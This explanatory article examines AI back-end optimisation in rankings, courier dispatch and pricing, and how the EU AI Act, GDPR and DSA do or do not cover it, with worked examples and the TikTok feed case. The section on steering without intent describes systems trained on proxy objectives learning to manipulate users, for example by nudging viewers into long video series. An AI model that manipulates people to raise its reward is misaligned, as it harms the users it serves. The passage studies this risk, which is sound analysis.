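# AI that shapes outcomes without anyone reading its output, and whether oversight misses it

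## How a system steers outcomes when nobody reads its output

Back-end optimisation is the use of an AI system to choose rankings, prices, assignments or routes that other software then applies, with no person reading the choice first. Online shops use it to order search results, hotels to set room rates, and delivery companies to match couriers with meals. A ranking or dispatch order takes effect as soon as the software produces it, without needing someone to read it and act on it as a chatbot's answer does.

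These systems usually produce too much output for people to read. *Meituan's Real Time Intelligent Dispatching Algorithms* (2025) reports that the Chinese company Meituan delivers more than 60 million orders a day with over five million active couriers. That is an average of about 700 orders a second.

Anyone who wants to govern AI systems whose output nobody reads has to ask whether these systems steer social outcomes, such as who gets seen, who gets work and what people pay, and whether oversight misses them. Oversight may miss them because many rules apply only when a person encounters an output, when a decision concerns one individual, or when somebody reviews cases one at a time.

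### The optimisation loop

The steps are much the same for a news feed and a delivery van. One example is a single food order in a city with several hundred available couriers.

1. The platform starts from data: how long each restaurant took over past orders, how fast couriers travelled, which offers they turned down.
2. A model trained on those records makes predictions. At DoorDash, an American delivery company, the first layer of the dispatch service estimates how an order will unfold if the company offers it to a particular courier.
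3. Engineers choose an objective, the quantity that the system should make as large or as small as possible. Here it might be total delivery time, or a weighted mix of lateness and cost.
4. A solver looks for the assignment that does best on the objective within certain limits (a courier can carry only so many bags). DoorDash passes its predictions to a mixed-integer optimisation model, a standard method for problems in which some of the answers must be whole numbers. Nobody can send half a courier.
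5. Software executes the choice by sending the offer to a courier's phone.
6. The trip produces new records, and these feed the next round of training.

The policy is the rule that turns inputs into choices. A person can check a single assignment and learn very little about the policy's overall effects, much as they can check one household's tax bill line by line and learn very little about how the tax code affects the country.

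Ranking a social media feed follows the same steps. The social network X published the code of its feed in January 2026. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, scores posts using each user's history of likes, replies and shares. According to X's documentation, quoted by the marketing news site PPC Land, the company removed "every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". The constrained choice is an ordering of posts, the app carries it out by displaying the posts in that order, and the user's next taps become data. Publishing the code now reveals less than it once did. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* points out that earlier versions openly showed a preference for Elon Musk's posts. Any such preference would now be inside the trained model, and reading the source code would not reveal it.

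*Managing Supply and Demand Balance Through Machine Learning* (Sajin, 2021) describes how DoorDash prices courier work at busy times. The system forecasts courier supply and customer demand, then allocates extra pay to couriers before expected shortages. Customers' fees stay the same. If the extra pay prevents a shortage, no shortage appears in the new data.

DoorDash generates possible delivery routes for each order and picks the best in real time, using predictions such as when the food will be ready. One company can combine several kinds of automated decisions. NVIDIA, the chipmaker, describes a DoorDash engine that recommends restaurants, assigns couriers, searches trillions of possible routes and calculates delivery prices as conditions change.

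### Who sees what

People meet the output of AI systems in three different ways, and arguments about "invisible" AI often run them together.

- A person reads the output itself. A loan officer looks at a credit score, or a patient reads a chatbot's answer, and then decides what to do.
- A person sees the result but neither the policy nor the alternatives. A feed and a price are both like this.
- Only machines act on the output. A dispatch plan for a whole city passes from the solver to the software that sends out the offers.

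Feeds and prices are visible, but the screen doesn't show the rule that produced them or how the same rule affected everyone else. *Visibility Allocation Systems* (Ionescu, Forsberg and colleagues, 2025) defines a sorting tool as one that takes a set of alternatives and a function that assigns each one a value, and returns the alternatives in order of value. The user sees the resulting order but not the function that determined it.

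People still see some of what a dispatch system does. A courier sees one assignment from the city-wide plan, as an offer on a phone, but never the whole plan. DoorDash tests changes to dispatch in simulations and experiments before adopting them. Its engineers can know a good deal about averages without reading any single assignment, though they will mostly know about the averages they chose to measure.

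### A worked example: two sellers

Suppose a marketplace ranks products by a simple formula:

Score = relevance + w × margin

Relevance is the predicted fit between a product and a search, margin is what the marketplace earns on a sale, and w is the weight engineers give to margin. Two sellers compete for the top place. The first result gets 30% of clicks and the second gets 10%. All the numbers are invented.

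| | w = 0.2 | w = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller A (relevance 0.80, margin 0.20) | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Seller B (relevance 0.75, margin 0.40) | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Top place | A | B |
| A's clicks per million searches | 300,000 | 100,000 |
| B's clicks per million searches | 100,000 | 300,000 |

The two sellers' scores tie at w = 0.25, and their order reverses above it. Raising w from 0.20 to 0.24 would have changed nothing for them, but raising it just past 0.25 cuts A's traffic by two-thirds.

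A reviewer who checked a page of results on either day would have approved it, because both orderings put two good matches at the top. The average relevance of what shoppers click falls only slightly, from about 0.79 to 0.76, while the marketplace's average margin per click rises from 0.25 to 0.35. Seller A takes the large loss, which shows up only when somebody adds up clicks across many searches and compares the two settings.

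In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Amazon's retail unit had pushed for the search algorithm to take account of products' profitability. According to Tech Brew (2019), the search team and company lawyers objected and lost. Amazon denied the report. In eSeller365's *Amazon Tweaks Its Search Algorithm to Boost Its Own Products*, a spokeswoman says that the company had not added profitability to its ranking criteria, but that it does consider long-term profitability when it deploys an algorithm. These statements could both be true. If a firm tests several formulas that don't include profit and keeps the one that earns most, profit is still part of the objective. Shoppers could not have told from their own search results whether profitability affected the rankings.

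In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) measured how a result's position on Google affects its clicks. They used a browser extension that rearranged the results at random each time a participant searched. Over five months, 85 people produced about 45,600 usable clicks. Swapping the top two results cut the original leader's click rate from 43% to 24%, a loss of 44%. Moving it down two places cut its clicks by more than half. On searches with a shopping box, demoting the leader and adding the box and advertisements above the results together cut its clicks by 66%. Feedback from an early test round gave no sign that users had noticed the changes.

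The researchers recruited participants through personal contact, so the figures are not estimates for all Google users, though the European Commission reported a similar effect for a two-place drop in its Google Shopping case, in which it fined Alphabet €2.42 billion for favouring its own comparison service. Position mattered less in the earlier data on search advertisements that *Performative Power* (2022) draws on, where the first slot earned about 21% more clicks than the next. The invented sellers therefore face a steeper drop than either measurement found for a single place, but not an absurd one.

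### Steering without intent

In the seller example, somebody chose w. Often nobody makes such a choice, and the steering comes from a proxy objective, an easily measured quantity that stands in for what the designers want. For example, a video service may want satisfied viewers but have only clicks and watch time to train on.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) defines a system as having an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour raises its reward during training. For example, nudging people into a long video series raises watch time, partly because viewers who have already spent hours on it are reluctant to stop. A system trained on watch time could learn to do this even though no designer asked for it. Making users more predictable could also raise a system's reward.

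A system with an incentive to manipulate its users may not learn to do so. It may have too little data or training to find the strategy, and a short horizon leaves less room for it, because nothing can make a viewer addicted in one step. Carroll and colleagues conclude only that nobody can rule out systems learning to manipulate people unintentionally. How much real feeds change their users is a separate empirical question.

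Feedback is the other way a system can steer outcomes. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) distinguishes several feedback loops by what the system's decision changes. The decision can change the person, as when a feed keeps showing someone cooking videos and they become a keen cook. It can change which data exist, as when a shop collects few clicks on the products it ranks low. It can also change the outcome itself.

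That last loop could make seller A's loss permanent. Suppose the marketplace estimates relevance from clicks. After the switch, B collects three times as many clicks as A, and a model that doesn't correct for position would raise B's estimated relevance as if shoppers preferred B. At w = 0.2, A's original lead was 0.01. If the new data narrow the gap in estimated relevance by more than that, B stays on top even after the engineers set w back to 0.2. This outcome is not certain, because search engineers have a large literature on correcting click data for position.

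Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, set out the general theory. A prediction is performative when it influences the thing it predicts. Recommendations can be self-fulfilling, because prominent display brings clicks. Traffic forecasts can be self-negating: drivers who hear that a road is clear fill it up. To see what this does to machine learning, let φ be the model now in use, θ a candidate to replace it, and D(·) the data that the world produces under a given model. The error of θ once deployed splits into two parts:

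Risk(θ, D(θ)) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first part is θ's error on the world as it stands, which ordinary learning reduces. The bracket is the change in error caused by θ altering the world. A model can score well by making the bracket negative, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. Each round of standard retraining tries to reduce only the first part, though deploying the model still shifts the data. A firm that tests versions on real users and keeps the best performer rewards reductions in both parts, even if nobody there has thought about the difference.

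Repeated retraining can also produce a model that looks optimal on data the model itself has shaped. Retraining converges on such a "performatively stable" model if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the loss function is suitably well behaved. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare these stable points to echo chambers. A better model may exist, but the data contain no sign of it. This matters for oversight because a system can pass every accuracy check on its own records after it has changed the people or the market those records describe.

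The effect is stronger when a system has more reach. A traffic service with millions of drivers changes traffic far more than a small rival does. In markets, one firm's prices are also part of another firm's data. This raises the question of algorithmic collusion, in which pricing software keeps prices above the competitive level, with or without an agreement between people.

### What sets oversight in motion

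A legal trigger is a fact that must be present before a rule applies to a system. In Europe, systems usually qualify as "AI", because the EU AI Act's definition is broad enough to cover software that infers recommendations or decisions from its inputs. When a rule doesn't apply, it is usually because the system doesn't meet the rule's other conditions.

An exposure trigger is met only when people interact with a system or are directly exposed to its output. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the Act has required providers to tell people when they are interacting directly with an AI system. In its guidelines on that article, the European Commission (2026) interprets interaction as a two-way exchange. It excludes recommender systems (software that selects and orders items for each user), single-turn route planners, and back-end calls between machines whose outputs are not meant to reach a person.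 This exclusion removes only the notice and does not affect any safety checks.

The EU AI Act's *Annex III* lists uses that make a system high-risk and so subject to duties such as risk management, logging and human oversight. The list includes systems meant to influence how people vote, but excludes those whose output people "are not directly exposed" to, such as tools for campaign logistics. Most entries have no such exception, including those for health insurance pricing and for allocating work tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. Under *Article 6* of the Act, the high-risk rules for Annex III systems apply from 2 December 2027.

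An individual-decision trigger requires a decision about a particular person. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A refused loan clearly fits this description. Moving w from 0.2 to 0.3 is harder to classify because the decision applies to all sellers and isn't about any particular one.

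Human review means that a person checks individual outputs, or can override them, before or after they take effect. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard, override or reverse its output. They must also be able to monitor the system for anomalies, which is a broader task than judging cases one by one.

An outcome audit measures a system's effects across many cases, whether or not anyone has read its outputs. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues did this in the browser experiment on Google, without access to Google's algorithm. The experiment was based on performative power, which is the largest average change in people's outcomes that a firm could cause by making any one of a given set of changes to its algorithm. Testing one such change gives a lower bound on performative power. Effects over years are much harder to measure. Ionescu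 and colleagues note that firms often develop and evaluate the parts of these systems in isolation and publish little about how they fit together. The systems also change so often that an auditor's findings may apply to a version no longer in use.

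## The view that the rules have a gap

The EU AI Act is the first comprehensive law on AI, and people who think it has a gap mostly share its aims but object to the conditions that trigger its duties. The heavier duties depend on a system's stated purpose. The duties to inform people mostly depend on somebody talking to the system or seeing or hearing what it made. Software that reorders sellers or picks a campaign's themes can meet neither condition and still affect who earns a living or who wins office.

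The European Commission's public explainer, *AI Act*, supports part of this argument by saying that the law is needed because existing legislation "is insufficient to address the specific challenges AI systems may bring". If so, only insufficient legislation governs whatever the Act leaves out. The Commission would likely answer, as the same page states, that most AI systems pose little or no risk.

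### How a system becomes high-risk

Article 6 sets out two ways an AI system can be high-risk. The first covers regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices, that EU law requires an outside body to check. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one.

The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. A system qualifies only if its intended purpose matches a specific use that the annex names in one of these areas. The list of uses is closed, and the Commission, which reviews it every year, can add a use only through a formal act and under set conditions.

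The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) gives the fullest account of which systems the Act treats as high-risk. The draft came out on 19 May 2026, with comments due by 23 June, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). No final version appears to have been published as of early December, though the European Partnership for Democracy's *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026) expected one by the end of the year. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The examples below reflect the Commission's current reading, which could still change.

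"Intended purpose" means the use that the provider describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. The provider is the organisation that develops a system or markets it under its own name. It cannot avoid the high-risk rules by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms of service while its marketing promotes them. The definition does not include the system's effects. For classification under Annex III, the European Commission calls the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant".

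This works well for a tool with a single task, such as software that sorts job applications. According to the gap view, it works badly for optimisers, because a provider can truthfully describe the purpose as more clicks or faster delivery and need not mention the side effects on sellers, couriers or voters.

A system on the list can also come off it. Article 6(3) exempts a system if it does one of four things:

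- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of human work that is already complete;
- detects patterns or deviations in past decisions, without replacing the human assessment;
- prepares material for an assessment that comes later.

Providers make this judgement themselves, and they must document it and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalise a provider that misclassifies a system to avoid the rules.

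### What a system avoids by staying off the list

Article 14 obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them in use and prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The overseers must be able to understand a system's capacities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. How well human reviewers do this is an empirical question, but Article 14 doesn't require oversight of systems that are not on the high-risk list.

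Nobody yet has that duty for systems on the list either. The Annex III duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and the national bodies that would check compliance were late. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products the date is 2 August 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service keeps up to date.

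Systems that were on the market before a cut-off date (2 August 2026 in the Commission's draft) fall under the high-risk rules only if their design later changes significantly. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change. Engineers adjust feeds and dispatch systems all the time, so whether the rules cover older ones will depend largely on which adjustments count as significant.

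Article 50, on transparency, applies whether or not a system is high-risk. Besides the notice to people who interact directly with an AI system, which providers may omit where the AI is obvious, it contains three main duties:

- Providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text must mark the output as artificial in a form that software can detect.
- Deployers, the organisations that use a system, must inform the people exposed to it if it recognises emotions or sorts people by biometric data.
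- Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility.

Providers of generative systems that were already on the market got until 2 December 2026 to add the marks. Piñeiro (2026), in *La Comisión publica directrices sobre las obligaciones de transparencia para los proveedores*, says Article 50's duties are meant to help people recognise when they are interacting with AI. That purpose is reasonable for a chatbot, but it offers little to someone whose problem is a ranking they never saw.

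Annex III does not list ranking sellers as a use, so Article 14 does not apply to the marketplace that gave margin more weight in its ranking. The duty to notify does not extend to recommender systems either. If Seller A loses two-thirds of its traffic, nobody has a duty under the AI Act to look for the loss, explain it or mention that AI produced the ranking.

### The election exception

The clearest example for the gap view is point 8(b) of Annex III, which covers election systems but makes an exception for output to which people are "not directly exposed". It applies to systems meant to influence the outcome of an election or referendum, as well as those meant to influence how people vote. According to the Act's preamble, on the European Commission's *Recital 62* page, legislators included the entry to address undue outside interference with the right to vote, and harm to democracy and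 the rule of law. Neither danger obviously requires voters to encounter the software's output.

In some respects the European Commission reads the entry broadly. A system can qualify whether or not it succeeds in influencing anyone, whoever uses it, and whether it aims at people's choice of candidate or at their decision to vote at all. Three examples fall inside:

- systems that target and deliver political advertisements;
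- chatbots that political actors use to win support for a candidate or policy;
- voter advice applications, which match a person's answers to the parties' positions.

Systems that fall outside the rules include those that schedule rallies, assign party members to them, select campaign topics, or predict which past donors will give again. The rules also leave out software that drafts slogans for a party to review and deliver.

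Ad targeting is itself back-end optimisation. A targeting system's output is a decision about whom to show which advert, and no voter reads that decision. Voters see the resulting advert, just as they see the leaflets and speeches that follow from a choice of topics. The two cases seem to differ because campaign staff stand between the topic software and the public, which makes the exposure indirect. The Commission gives no general test for how many steps may separate the software from the voter.

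One example in the draft is hard to reconcile with the exposure condition. The Commission notes that influencing an election's outcome can go beyond voting and include redrawing constituency boundaries. Software that draws boundaries can decide who wins a seat without changing anyone's vote, and voters see its output only as a line on a map. If the condition is applied strictly, the entry does not cover such software, even though the Commission used it as an illustration.

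EPD broadly welcomes the draft and calls its scope much wider than expected. But it wants the Commission to include systems that analyse voter data, like those associated with Cambridge Analytica, whenever their results feed directly into efforts to influence voters. The draft excludes systems that only inform the public or other interested parties, and EPD points out that the same analysis often goes straight into microtargeting or campaign strategy.

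But EPD would itself exclude software that maintains or verifies lists of eligible voters, because the function is administrative, though it grants that errors could indirectly affect participation. This looks like a mistake on the gap view. Someone the software wrongly removes from the roll may be unable to vote, and may learn of it only at the polling station.

### Could a choice of topics swing an election?

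The exclusion of topic selection matters only if the choice of topics can change results, which it plausibly can. Voters tend to judge candidates partly on the issues they have in mind, an effect political scientists call priming. A candidate whom the public trusts on transport and distrusts on crime gains when the campaign focuses on transport.

Suppose 200,000 people vote in a mayoral race and a candidate is behind by 101,000 votes to 99,000. The campaign can send one leaflet to 100,000 voters. A leaflet on housing would win over a net 0.4% of recipients from the opponent, and one on buses would win over 1.6%. (All the numbers are invented.)

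| Leaflet | Voters who switch | Candidate | Opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99,000 | 101,000 |
| Housing | 400 | 99,400 | 100,600 |
| Buses | 1,600 | 100,600 | 99,400 |

Software that picks buses over housing decides the election, and under the draft it is a logistical tool.

Real effects are often smaller than this. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2018) drew on 49 US field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect of contact and advertising on people's choice of candidate in general elections was zero. They found exceptions, such as when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the other side invested heavily in finding voters it could persuade. A campaign in that situation can gain a lot by choosing the right subject.

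Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024), in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*, analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. The advertisements differed in persuasiveness by small but meaningful amounts, and common theories about what persuades people poorly predicted which would do best. Testing therefore gives a campaign information that its strategists lack. The experiments recorded survey answers, not votes, and the advertisements differed in more than their topics.

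A choice of topics could swing a close race but would probably change nothing in most other races. This makes the exclusion questionable but hardly shows that topic software is as dangerous as the systems on the list. Campaigns have always chosen their subjects, and opponents and journalists can at least hear the result and answer it. Classifying the software as high-risk would not ban it. The European Commission treats political persuasion as legitimate and describes the high-risk rules as safeguards on it.

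### Work, prices, infrastructure and companies

Where Annex III has no exposure condition, other conditions determine whether an optimiser is on the list. The European Commission puts some systems on the list and leaves off others that are rather similar.

| Area | High-risk | Not high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Allocating work | Scheduler that ranks workers by punctuality, ratings and declined shifts | Dispatcher that goes only by distance to the delivery, as a general rule |
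| Pay and prices | Software that sets ride-hailing drivers' pay from ratings and acceptance rates | Software that sets consumer prices without affecting pay or other working conditions |
| Road traffic | System that adjusts traffic lights | System that analyses traffic flow without directly triggering changes |
| Credit | Scoring a person | Scoring a company from its accounts |

On work, the Commission separates a worker's behaviour and personal traits from neutral, external facts such as availability or location. It counts response times and acceptance rates as behaviour, which makes the proximity exclusion narrower than it sounds. A dispatch system would be high-risk if it learned from the offers couriers had turned down and this affected who got the next one. It would avoid that classification only if it ignored such records and used only objective criteria.

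Even a rule based only on proximity can distribute work unevenly, since couriers who wait in some districts will be near fewer restaurants. The Commission adds that neutral criteria must not be a proxy for nationality or ethnicity. Checking whether distance is such a proxy means comparing outcomes across groups of couriers, but the AI Act does not require a provider that has judged its system out of scope to do this. The European Union's July regulation makes such checks easier by letting organisations process sensitive personal data, in exceptional cases, to look for bias in systems that are not high-risk. The provision explicitly does not oblige organisations to carry out these checks.

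Consumer pricing falls outside Annex III mainly because no entry covers it. The annex does list risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, and its employment entry covers pay. A ride-hailing app's pricing system can therefore be listed because it affects drivers' pay, while a hotel's pricing system is not.

Infrastructure AI counts only if it is a safety component and a member state has identified its operator as critical. The system must directly protect the infrastructure and so prevent physical harm to people or property. The Commission excludes systems that only optimise efficiency or cost, and it does not count infringements of rights as relevant harm. The July regulation added a similar exclusion to Article 6. AI used solely for performance optimisation or service efficiency, in aspects unrelated to safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger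 health and safety.

The gap view is about systems that work as intended, but this test concerns what happens when a system breaks down. A traffic-light controller is on the list because a malfunction could cause crashes. If it worked perfectly but kept one neighbourhood waiting longer every day, the wait would not affect its classification.

Several entries also cover only systems that evaluate "natural persons", meaning human beings rather than companies. Sole traders count as natural persons, yet the Commission excludes a system that scores the owner of an unincorporated business using only business data. It also excludes the assessment of an owner whose personal finances back a company loan, because the company is the main beneficiary. A small firm's owner and staff can lose their income through such a decision.

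### Feeds, and an amendment that failed

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add a separate entry to Annex III for the systems that very large social media platforms use to recommend user-generated content. The Parliament's text also contained the election entry, with its exception for indirect exposure. In the negotiations that followed, legislators kept the election entry but dropped the one on recommender systems, perhaps partly because the Digital Services Act already placed duties on the same platforms.

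Three years later, the European Commission addressed feeds in the draft guidelines. It wrote that general recommender systems that carry political content among other things "de facto, have the potential to influence political opinions", but that they should not be classed as high-risk because influencing elections is not their intended purpose. This is stronger evidence for the gap view than the rally schedulers are, because recommender systems reach far more people.

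It is also evidence for a slightly different gap. The exclusion follows from the requirement of intent, not from a lack of exposure, since people look at their feeds for hours. A rule that covered indirect exposure would therefore not remove the exclusion.

EPD asks the Commission to state separately from the advertising example that a recommender system specifically tuned to promote or suppress electoral content is in scope. This seems right in principle, but the tuning could be hard to prove in a feed like X's, where the published code no longer shows such preferences.

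Some legal scholars object to the list as a whole. Sandra Wachter of Oxford argued in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives* (2024) that the list omits important uses, including recommender systems and pricing algorithms.

### What the same text closes off

The European Commission also answers several of the worries behind the gap view, at least for systems on the list. A provider cannot take a system off the list by adding a human reviewer, and a shift scheduler that runs unattended has the same classification as one whose rosters a manager approves. Human involvement matters only as evidence that the system's task is minor enough for one of the exemptions.

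Software that ranks material rarely qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task. But if the software scores or ranks the material, or labels it "useful" or "less useful", the Commission expects it to affect the assessment more broadly and refuses the exemption.

Providers also cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting a system into harmless-looking parts. The Commission judges linked modules together if their joint output materially influences an individual decision in a listed use. If the software that picks campaign topics passes its choice straight to a module that targets advertisements, the two would probably count as one high-risk system, but the software stays outside the category if it sends a memo to a speechwriter instead.

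Finally, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling here means using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability, interests or performance at work. Many of the optimisers that affect individuals do this, including most systems for targeting political advertisements.

Nannini (2025), in *From Categorical to Contextual*, argues that the profiling rule creates a perverse incentive. A provider that openly uses personal data to personalise can never claim an exemption, while one with an opaque system that avoids profiling may be able to. Nannini argues that the Act treats processing data as if it were the same as influencing behaviour. He proposes that regulators weigh how much a system contributes to a decision, whether people can reverse the outcome, how transparent the system is and how much control users have.

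These are sensible questions to ask about a feed or a dispatch system, but Nannini proposes them to interpret the "significant risk" threshold in Article 6(3), which can only remove systems from the Annex III list. The same limit applies to the Commission's four answers. Profiling prevents a listed system from being exempted but does not add an unlisted one to the annex. A shop that profiles every customer to decide what to show them is therefore not covered, and neither is the marketplace that demoted seller A. To cover them, the Commission would have to add a new use to the annex, or legislators would have to amend it.

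## The view that existing law already covers the effects

The AI Act does not help seller A, but other laws apply to the marketplace. Competition law forbids a dominant company from abusing its position. Discrimination law forbids rules that put some groups at a disadvantage without good reason, and consumer law forbids practices that mislead shoppers. These laws cover a company's conduct and its results, so they apply even if nobody read the software's output or the company didn't use AI at all. People who think these laws are enough see no need for a new legal trigger for back-end optimisation.

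They also doubt that every loss calls for a remedy, since any ranking puts someone second. If the marketplace isn't dominant, has no stake in seller B and disadvantages no protected group, then seller A has lost a good position that it had no right to keep, much as a brand can lose its place on a supermarket shelf. They see no obvious reason why the campaign software's choice of buses over housing should need special rules when human strategists may legally make the same choice.

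### What wider duties would cost

Most back-end optimisation handles routine matters, such as where a warehouse stores its boxes, which path data takes through a busy network and when a supermarket's freezers run. A law triggered by any AI output that nobody reads would cover these systems too.

Some lawyers think the existing duties already go too far. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems, and calls this summer's changes "more cosmetic than real". Extending those demands to thousands of dispatch and stock-control systems would make the problem worse.

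The European Commission estimated the costs in 2021, when it proposed the Act. Meeting the high-risk requirements would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average system, and verifying compliance another €3,000 to €7,500. Organisations using the system would spend €5,000 to €8,000 a year on human oversight. The first-year total is roughly €14,000 to €22,500, though a firm that has to set up a quality-management system from scratch could pay far more.

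Whether such duties are worth it depends mostly on what share of systems would do serious harm. If C is the cost per system, p is that share and e is the fraction of the harm the duties prevent, the duties pay for themselves only if the average harmful system would do more than C / (p × e) in damage. If C is €20,000 and e is one half, that threshold is €40,000 / p.

| Share of systems that would do serious harm | Damage each must do for the duties to pay |
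|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | €400,000 |
| 1 in 100 | €4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | €40 million |

This is a good argument against a blanket duty, but a weaker one against a duty limited to, say, ranking and pricing systems with millions of users, where the share of systems that cause harm and the damage they do could both be much higher. Nobody knows the true share, partly because nobody has to look for harm in systems that are not on the list.

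### The Commission's review

The view has some official support. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (COM(2026) 234), published in May 2026, is the first yearly review of the AI Act's banned practices and high-risk uses. It recommended no additions to the high-risk list. Its conclusion singled out one potential gap, which concerns systems that generate child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images.

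Under the Commission's test for new bans, a practice must be harmful and missing from the existing list, and the rest of EU law must leave a gap. To add a high-risk use, the Commission must show that it poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It examined a proposal to add the ranking systems that platforms use to give public-interest broadcasters suitable visibility, and decided that they did not meet this standard.

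Most member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the bans. The European Commission reports only that "many" of those present saw no need to change the high-risk list. Their main reason was that it was too early to tell. The meetings took place in May and June 2025, when the high-risk rules did not yet apply and the guidelines did not exist. The states' position looks more like reluctance to reopen a new law than a judgement that other laws are sufficient.

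A public consultation drew 547 responses, and about a fifth of respondents proposed additions to the high-risk list. The Commission counted respondents who skipped the question as satisfied with the list, so not all of the remaining four-fifths endorsed it. Companies sent 150 of the responses and consumer organisations sent five.

The Commission also reviewed 3,791 AI incidents that an OECD database had recorded between January 2024 and May 2025. Almost half fell outside the AI Act or under other EU laws. The database mostly collects media reports, so it is poorly suited to finding cases of back-end optimisation. A courier who gets fewer offers because a dispatch formula changed is unlikely to make the news.

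Several respondents raised addictive design. The Commission answered that the Act's bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people already cover the most harmful cases, and that consumer law and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, may cover others. It still promised to monitor whether these laws protect people well enough.

It also left other uses for monitoring, including tenant screening, debt collection, and car and home insurance. Some respondents wanted the infrastructure entry to cover systems that keep a service reliable without being safety components, but the Commission said it needed more evidence on how widely operators use such systems and what harm they do. Two months later, before any such evidence had appeared, legislators wrote the exclusion for pure performance optimisation into Article 6.

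The review could not have helped seller A anyway, because the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas of Annex III, and ranking sellers does not obviously belong to any of them. The areas themselves are not due for review until August 2028.

In November the Commission proposed to replace one of the laws it had relied on in May. The proposed act would repeal the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, turn its substance into a directly applicable regulation and add nearly twenty new obligations, according to *The Digital Fairness Act* (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, 2026). A 2024 evaluation had found EU consumer law sound in principle but less and less effective against problems such as addictive design and personalisation. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) cites the Commission's impact assessment, which estimates that the new rules could prevent €13.7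 billion in harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time.

This is hard to reconcile with the claim that the old laws were enough. But the proposal fits a more modest version of the view, in which lawmakers update consumer law when it falls behind and leave the AI Act's triggers unchanged.

### How the Digital Services Act reaches ranking

The DSA applies to recommender systems directly, and none of its duties depends on whether a system is high-risk under the AI Act.

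Article 27 requires online platforms to state the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance. A marketplace that gives substantial weight to margin would have to say so. It would not have to publish the weight itself, w, so its terms might stay the same when engineers raised w from 0.2 to 0.3 and seller A lost its place.

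The strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 38 requires them to offer at least one version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. This does not help seller A, because the invented formula uses no information about the shopper.

Under Article 34, the same companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including risks from the design of their recommender systems. These risks include effects on fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires the companies to take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against the risks they find. Together, the two articles come close to requiring what supporters of the gap view want, because they cover a system's effects across a whole population, whatever its stated purpose.

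### The TikTok case

On 6 November 2026 the European Commission announced its first direct challenge to how a large social network recommends content. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, TikTok's feed shows people more of whatever they interact with, even when the subject is sadness, isolation or body image. The Commission preliminarily concluded that TikTok had neither properly assessed this "rabbit hole" effect nor done enough to reduce it.

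Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*, reports that investigators deliberately studied videos that broke neither the law nor TikTok's own rules, such as those in the "what I eat in a day" trend. A moderator checking these videos one by one would have had no reason to remove any of them, because the alleged harm comes from seeing hundreds in a row. The investigators obtained internal documents and analysed about 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. One official said they "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

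TikTok's 2025 risk assessment, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, acknowledges that repeated viewing can harm people even when each video follows the rules. TikTok's main remedy is "dispersion", which means not recommending similar videos on sensitive themes in a row. The company rated the remaining risk as medium, partly on the basis of how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Isola points out that the number of removals is not evidence of whether dispersion works, because dispersion deals with videos that do not break the rules. TikTok also gave a single rating to a broad category of risks, which makes it hard to tell how it judged rabbit holes.

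The company may have had better evidence. Martin cites a Bloomberg report that TikTok kept about 10% of its users in a control group that did not receive changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with everyone else would directly measure what the changes did.

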